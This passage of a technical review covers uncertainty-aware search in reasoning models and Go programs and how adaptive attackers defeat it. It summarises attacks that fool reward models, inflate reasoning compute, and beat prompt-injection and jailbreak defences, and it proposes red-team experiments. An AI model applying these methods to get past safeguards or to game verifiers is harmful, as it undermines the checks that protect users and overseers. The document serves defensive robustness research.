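The search starts with seven passes per candidate and labels a candidate as uncertain if its passes have a high variance. An uncertain candidate gets more passes if its average plus a bonus is within 0.04 of the best average among the other candidates. The bonus is 0.3·√(2 ln t/K), where t is the step number and K is the number of passes. The search then gives each candidate a number of continuations proportional to e^(average/0.2).

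The last rule already protects underrated steps to some extent. If the search allocates 16 continuations in the shirt problem, A gets 4, B 6, C 5 and D 1.

The bonus doesn't depend on the candidate's own variance. With seven passes, it is about 0.20 for every candidate at the fifth step and 0 at the first, because ln 1 = 0. At the first step, A would therefore be too far behind B to get more passes, even though Cinquin and colleagues found the PRM least reliable at early steps.

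More passes also help only partly, because they give a more precise average of the network's scores, but that average may still be wrong. In Song and colleagues' example, if the wrong step's average settles at 0.85 and the other step's at 0.76, the wrong step gets 61 percent of the continuations divided between the two.

#### The learned budget controller

In a second version, a small network adjusts these settings during the search. Its inputs are the scores, their uncertainty, the current depth and the remaining budget. It sets the budgets for extra passes and continuations, the two thresholds for re-evaluation, and how strongly each allocation favours high scores.

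The controller first learns to imitate the fixed rules, then improves by trial and error over 500 rounds. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.05 times the share of the budget it used. A correct answer that uses the whole budget still gets 0.95, so the reward depends much more on correctness than on saving computation.

#### Linear and sublinear losses

Song and colleagues support the method with two theoretical results. The first concerns a search that always follows the highest score. At each of T steps, the candidates include an unfamiliar one with probability ε, in which case the search chooses wrongly with probability at least ρ. Each wrong choice lowers the final chance of success by at least Δ. The expected loss is then at least TερΔ, which grows linearly with T. With ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the expected loss over ten steps is at least 10 percentage points. The assumptions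 can't hold for arbitrarily long solutions, because the chance of success can't fall below zero.

The second result concerns a search that averages K_t random evaluations of each candidate at step t and adds a bonus of √(2 ln t/K_t). Apart from a constant, its loss is at most

2ε · Σ √(2 ln t/K_t),

summed from step 2 to step T. If K_t grows in proportion to t, the bound grows only as ε√(T ln T).

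This result assumes that the evaluations are unbiased, meaning they average out to the true value. A verifier that consistently overrates a certain kind of mistake violates this assumption. The bonus is the same for all candidates at a step, so it can't change their order, and the improvement comes entirely from averaging more evaluations. If K_t stays at seven, the bound grows as T√(ln T), which is faster than linear.

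#### The results

Song and colleagues tested 15 pairs of language models and PRMs with budgets of 4 to 256 candidate paths. They equalised computation by counting one generated step as 18 PRM passes. On MATH-500, the fixed rules averaged 70.6 percent and DORA, the strongest competing search, averaged 68.8. Song and colleagues report 73.7 percent for the controller, but the individual results in their table average 72.4. On the 30 problems of AIME24, a 2024 mathematics contest, DORA averaged 13.6 percent, the fixed rules 15.9 and the controller 17.4.

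They also removed the uncertainty estimates from both versions. The table gives the resulting accuracy on MATH-500, in percent. Math-Shepherd is a PRM trained separately from either language model.

| Language model and PRM | Fixed rules, without then with uncertainty | Controller, without then with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen PRM | 85.6, then 87.7 | 85.5, then 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math-Shepherd | 80.4, then 84.7 | 82.2, then 86.5 |
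| Llama-3.1-8B, Math-Shepherd | 57.7, then 64.5 | 61.0, then 66.6 |

The gains were larger with Math-Shepherd, which fits the idea that uncertainty matters most when a verifier scores unfamiliar text. However, the fixed rules without uncertainty also used one pass instead of several, so the gain there may come partly from averaging. A comparison with a search that gave every candidate the same number of passes would show whether directing passes to uncertain candidates helps.

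### Spending less where the steps agree

In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use uncertainty mainly to save computation. They found that most continuations from the same partial solution are nearly identical in meaning, so generating many of them adds little. They measure uncertainty by how much the proposed next steps differ in meaning, not by how reliable the verifier is.

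If the steps differ little, the search keeps the best two of four and later generates two continuations of each instead of four, which produces 4 new candidates instead of 16. The verifier's ranking doesn't change.

The method cut the text generated per MATH-500 problem from 134,000 tokens to 14,000 when used with MCTS and the language model Qwen3-32B, with the model's own confidence as the score. Accuracy rose from 88 to 89 percent. Most savings were smaller. With GPT-4o and beam search, the method used 40 percent fewer tokens on MATH-500, and accuracy fell from 68 to 67 percent.

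As with ensembles, steps that agree aren't necessarily right. Steps can also look almost identical but differ in a single sign. If three steps conclude that x is 12 and a fourth correctly concludes that it is −12, the spread may be small enough for the search to drop the two lowest scorers, possibly including the correct step. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such steps can violate their theory's assumptions, and that the theory sets no limit on the probability of discarding a correct branch.

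### Three ways to use the same doubt

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* that an uncertainty signal can be adequate for one kind of decision but not for another. In a search over reasoning steps, doubt about a score could be a reason to keep a path, penalise it, or spend more computation on it.

The table compares the first two uses by adding or subtracting one standard deviation. The overrated step comes from Song and colleagues' example, and the underrated step is A in the shirt problem, which is compared with B.

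| Rule | Overrated wrong step against correct step | Underrated correct step against wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.85 against 0.76 | 0.60 against 0.70 |
| Keep doubtful paths (add) | 1.03 against 0.79 | 0.80 against 0.75 |
| Penalise doubtful paths (subtract) | 0.67 against 0.73 | 0.40 against 0.65 |

A search that keeps doubtful paths is less likely to discard steps the verifier underrated, but more likely to follow steps it overrated. Penalising doubtful paths has the opposite effect. The value model that uses a distribution keeps them, which suits the failures that Yu and colleagues diagnosed. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) instead makes the step scores more conservative. It models uncertainty in both the PRM and the language model, and reports better results on reasoning problems that combine text and images.

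More computation can correct errors in both directions, but only if it provides new information. Repeated dropout passes mostly measure the same verifier more precisely. Completing a path provides new information because the verifier then has a full solution to score. In the scaling study, Yu and colleagues completed each candidate once and used the verifier's score for the complete solution rather than its score for the partial path. The search then kept a viable path 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points more often, depending on the problem set.

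Song and colleagues suggest that their method both filters out overrated steps and recovers underrated ones. Because the final allocation does not penalize uncertainty, the method's fixed rules do this only if the extra passes lower the average for overrated steps and raise it for underrated ones.

A search could also treat uncertainty differently at different stages. Early on, it makes sense to keep some paths with uncertain scores, because a dropped path can't be recovered. When the system has to choose one complete solution, an overrated path is the greater danger, so it makes more sense to penalize uncertainty. Greshler and colleagues found that this combination worked in mazes, but only when the search knew the true size of each error.

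## What an attacker can still do in each case

Most of the experiments on uncertainty-aware search had no attacker. They used ordinary players as opponents, or a language model that wrote answers without trying to deceive the evaluator. An attacker who knows the method would look for errors it doesn't allow for.

| Method | Errors it allows for | What an attacker must now achieve | Main cost | Adaptive test |
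|---|---|---|---|---|
| More ordinary search | Errors that a deeper search exposes | A trap longer than the search can follow | More time on every move | Yes, and the ring attack still won most games |
| Conspiracy-number search | A few wrong leaves | Several wrong leaves, or one shared cause | Memory and search depth | None found |
| Leaf-disjoint strategies | Independent errors | One cause that spoils every strategy | Extra leaves for each strategy | None found |
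| KataGo's error weighting | Errors the network predicts | An overrated position with a small predicted error | Almost none | Partial |
| Pessimistic epistemic search | Errors in unfamiliar positions | An overrated position that looks familiar | Good but unfamiliar moves | None found |
| Value ensembles | Errors that differ between members | A position that every member overrates | Several networks per leaf | None found |
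| Risk-averse search | Bad luck, or a wrong model of the environment | In Go, hardly more than before | Average return | None found |
| Disagreement alarms | Errors that search corrects | An error that policy, value and search share | False alarms and longer searches | None found |
| Pessimistic best-of-N | Rare, unfamiliar or disputed answers | An overrated answer that looks familiar or fools every model, or many copies of one | Good but unusual answers | None found |
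| Uncertainty-aware reasoning search | Verifier scores that vary | A confident verifier error | Extra steps or verifier passes | None found |

"None found" means searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no adaptive test, though one may exist elsewhere. Error weighting is marked "partial" because Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker against a KataGo that used it, but nobody trained a second attacker against the same network with weighting switched off.

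### The nearest test

The closest experiment, in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026), tested ordinary search in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game in which players can't see each other's cards. Rubin built an agent that samples possible versions of the hidden cards, which Rubin calls worlds, and plays the plan with the highest average score across them. Rubin trained a separate attacker against each of two versions of this agent, and a third against ByteRL, the game's champion program, which doesn't search.

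| Victim | Its attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% |
| Search over 16 worlds | 61.9% |
| Search over 64 worlds | 69.3% |

With identical decks and alternating first moves, each side would win half the games if both played perfectly. The attacker's win rate was about 40 percentage points above that 50% against ByteRL, but only 12 and 19 points above it against the searching agents.

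The searching agent uses a different network from ByteRL's, and Rubin didn't attack that network without search, so some of the improvement may come from the network rather than the search. Some may also come from greater playing strength. The attacked agents knew which cards were in the opponent's deck, and a searching agent with that knowledge won 59.6 percent of its games against ByteRL. Each attack is a single training run, so the difference between 16 and 64 worlds is hard to interpret. The search also makes no allowance for evaluator errors, so the result doesn't show whether making one would help.

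### Errors made with confidence

A penalty for uncertainty gives an attacker a reason to look for options that the evaluator overrates with low uncertainty. Researchers have found many such errors in image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes a detector that used a classifier's uncertainty to reject manipulated images. On a standard set of small photographs, the detector caught 96 percent of them and wrongly rejected 1 percent of ordinary images. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) introduced manipulated images that are misclassified with high confidence and low uncertainty, which a detector of this kind would miss.

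Ensembles can fail in the same way. In examples from *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), an adversarially trained ensemble gave wrong answers with more than 90 percent confidence on images unlike its training data. But on one set of images, the attack didn't work against an ordinary ensemble, which became more uncertain as the manipulation grew stronger.

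In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write poor answers that a chosen reward model scores highly. It succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against three leading reward models. In a controlled test it succeeded on every new prompt, while two older attacks designed for text classifiers succeeded on 0 and 19 percent. A designer who had tried only the older attacks would have thought the reward model fairly safe.

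The attack by Bukharin and colleagues searches for answers that one reward model overrates and a second scores low. A pessimistic ensemble of the two models would reject many of these answers, so the attack doesn't show that such an ensemble would fail. To beat the ensemble, an attacker would have to find answers that both models overrate, which this attack doesn't search for.

They also found that disagreement between two reward models had a correlation with answer quality of −0.05 for the language model's ordinary answers and −0.70 for the attacker's. The second figure is partly due to the method, since the attacker was rewarded for answers that the second model scored low. Still, it suggests that a disagreement penalty works best against an attacker who isn't trying to avoid it.

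### False doubt about the best move

An attacker can also raise the evaluator's uncertainty about a good option. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) calls this an under-confidence attack, and calls an attack that hides uncertainty an over-confidence attack. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes an attack that makes a classifier's confidence misleading without changing its predictions. Such an attack wouldn't affect a program that ignores confidence, but it could mislead a pessimistic search, which uses confidence to choose a move.

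Suppose move A captures a group and wins 80 percent of the time, while move B is a quiet defensive move that wins 65 percent. The evaluator gets both values right, and the search subtracts one standard deviation from each.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Usual deviation | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Usual score | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Deviation after the opponent's strange moves | 0.25 | 0.03 |
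| New score | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The strange moves make the position after A look unfamiliar, so the program switches to B and gives up 15 percentage points. An ordinary search would still play A.

If the penalty is β standard deviations, B replaces A once β times the difference in their standard deviations exceeds the difference in their values. The attacker needs a difference in standard deviations of more than 0.15 when β = 1, but only more than 0.075 when β = 2. A stronger penalty therefore makes this attack easier.

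A designer could cap the penalty at, say, 0.10. If the estimated values are right, false doubt can then make the program lose at most 0.10 in value per move. But the search would accept any bad move whose estimate is more than 0.10 above those of the good moves, however uncertain that estimate is.

Nobody appears to have tried this attack on a Go program. To change how the program ranks its moves, the attack has to raise the uncertainty of some moves more than others. This seems feasible, because punishing a strange move may lead to an unfamiliar position, while a quiet reply keeps the board more normal. Kohankhaki and colleagues found that the precision of their learned uncertainty estimate had a very strong effect on performance, so an attacker who distorts such an estimate could seriously weaken the program's play.

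A safety rule can exclude the best move, as happened with the patch that stopped KataGo from passing too early. Wang and colleagues found that one adversary learned to set up a seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones. In one such position, the unpatched KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version isn't allowed to pass, so it plays into the standoff and loses by 25.5 points. This adversary consistently beat the patched program but lost to the unpatched one, so the patch had created the weakness.

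### Doubt everywhere

Some methods use more computation when they are uncertain, and an attacker can try to waste it. Suppose a Go program normally uses 1,600 visits per move but runs a search of 500,000 visits when an alarm fires, and has enough time for two of these long searches per game. An opponent who triggers two alarms in harmless positions uses up both searches before setting the real trap. If long searches were unlimited, an alarm on every move would make the game take about 300 times as much computation.

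Attacks on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, already exploit this kind of flexibility. *OverThink* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model use more computation to answer, without trying to make the answer wrong. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow systems down, this attack increased the amount of reasoning by up to 46 times while the answers stayed correct, so monitoring accuracy alone wouldn't reveal it. The survey also describes another attack that made models write about 19,000 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as for ordinary queries.

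Wasted reasoning can also coincide with worse decisions. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, studied o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. They also found an attack that makes a model easier to fool by getting it to reason less. This attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and a monitor could flag the unusually short reasoning.

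### What adaptive attackers did to other defences

Adaptive attacks have been defeating defences for image classifiers for years, including thirteen that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke in 2020. Zaremba and colleagues quote Carlini's summary of the field: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere."

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found much the same with language models. They tested 12 defences against requests for forbidden content and against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90 percent of the time. For two defences that rely on extra prompting, success rates rose from as low as 1 percent with a fixed set of attacks to above 95 percent with adaptive attacks. Human attackers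 in a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants also succeeded in every scenario they attempted.

These results are a good reason to distrust any defence that has been tested only against fixed attacks. They don't measure how much the defences protect against an attacker with limited resources, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the attacker's computation but doesn't include attacks adapted to particular defences. Judging whether a defence makes attacks need more computation requires measuring the computation used by attacks adapted to it.

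### Longer reasoning as a defence

Giving a language model more time to reason is the closest equivalent to giving a Go program more visits, although the model usually extends one line of text rather than searching a tree. Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning often drove attack success towards zero on tasks with clear rules, such as solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text. They had not trained the models against these attacks, and some of the attacks were adaptive.

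When the rules were ambiguous, attackers kept finding loopholes, and more reasoning by the model did little to stop them. Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview and succeeded at all five reasoning levels. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models on fixed sets of attacks. When the limit on reasoning rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 percent to about 75 percent. Its success rate at protecting secrets in its prompt rose from about 60 percent to about 80 percent. The models' refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed.

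Judging the reasoning itself instead of the final answer reversed the effect. One model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent as its reasoning grew longer. If each token has a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one of L tokens does is 1 − (1 − p)^L. When p is one in 10,000, that chance is 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. Hiding the reasoning helps, but a model that uses outside tools while it reasons can still do harm before it answers.

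*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the benefits vary because extra computation helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. It also finds larger gains in models that are already more robust. The Go results partly fit this pattern. Search alone gave KataGo limited protection against the ring attack, and combining search with retraining gave more. However, newly trained attackers still won most of their games against the retrained KataGo at 512 visits.

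### Is a more expensive attack enough?

A defence that increases the compute needed for an attack is useful even if the attack can still succeed. Wang and colleagues' adversary won 65 percent of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits after using 4.7 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 94 percent after using 7.6 percent. If a defence made the attack take ten times as much compute, reaching 94 percent would take about three-quarters of KataGo's training compute. An attacker with that much compute might do as well by training a strong Go program. Wang and colleagues think much more training on adversarial positions could eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical.

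But the attacker has to train only once, while the defender has to run the extra search on every move. Other people can then copy the attacker's strategy, as the Go expert did from game records. Tseng and colleagues report that quadrupling a retrained victim's search to 1,024 visits slightly more than quadrupled the compute needed to attack it, largely because the training games took longer. Much of the apparent protection may therefore come from the victim playing more slowly.

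Uncertainty penalties don't help when the evaluator is wrong but its uncertainty is low. Suppose one position in 10,000 lets an attacker win, and the evaluator's uncertainty is high enough for the penalty to work in 99 percent of these positions. An attacker who tests positions at random now needs a million tests on average instead of 10,000. But the remaining positions still let the attacker win, and a larger penalty won't remove them. An attacker who learns from each failure may also find them much faster.

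Both arguments can be correct. In this example, finding the attack takes a hundred times as much effort, but the attack does just as much damage. The increase in a real program depends on how easily an attacker can move from errors the evaluator detects to errors it misses, and no experiment has measured that.

### A decisive experiment

The experiment would use one KataGo network with three kinds of search: ordinary averaging, error weighting and a pessimistic penalty. A further version could use an ensemble. Each victim would get the same computation per move, because otherwise a slow defence would look protective just by making the attacker's training games take more computation.

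Researchers would train at least three attackers against each victim, with the same budget and different starting points, because a single attacker can get stuck and make the victim look more robust than it is. This probably happened with three of Tseng and colleagues' nine victims. They looked fairly robust against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the ninth adversary later beat them too.

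The attackers would also need an accurate model of the defended search. Wang and colleagues' usual method predicts the victim's moves from its policy output, so it would miss any changes a penalty makes to them. They suggest training a copy of the victim's network to predict the moves the victim actually plays against the adversary. Without such a model, a defence could seem to work because the attacker predicted the victim's moves badly, even if the victim's decisions hadn't improved.

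The main results would be:

- **Attack cost:** the computation an attacker needs to win half its games, with the full curve of win rate against training.
- **Win rate:** the best result within the budget, at several levels of victim search.
- **Ordinary strength:** the Elo each defended program gains or loses against the undefended one at equal computation.

Every attacker should then play every victim. If an attacker trained against the pessimistic search also beats ordinary search, it is probably exploiting errors the two searches share. If it beats only the pessimistic search, the defence may have created a new weakness, as the passing patch did.

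Repeating the original attack from scratch takes about 2,200 GPU-days. Training three attackers against each of two victims would take about 13,300, close to the 15,900 that Wang and colleagues estimate for training KataGo. Starting from an existing ring attack would take much less compute. Tseng and colleagues needed 293 extra GPU-days for their attack on the May 2024 network, so six such runs would take about 1,760. But those runs would probably keep producing ring attacks, so at least one attacker per victim should start without that strategy. A small game with a computable best response would be a good first trial because researchers could compare the exploitability the attackers found with the true value.

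The same design would work for best-of-N selection. Two attackers with equal budgets would learn to write bad answers that win, one under the plain reward score and the other under the penalised score. The change in accuracy on normal prompts would measure the loss of ordinary strength.
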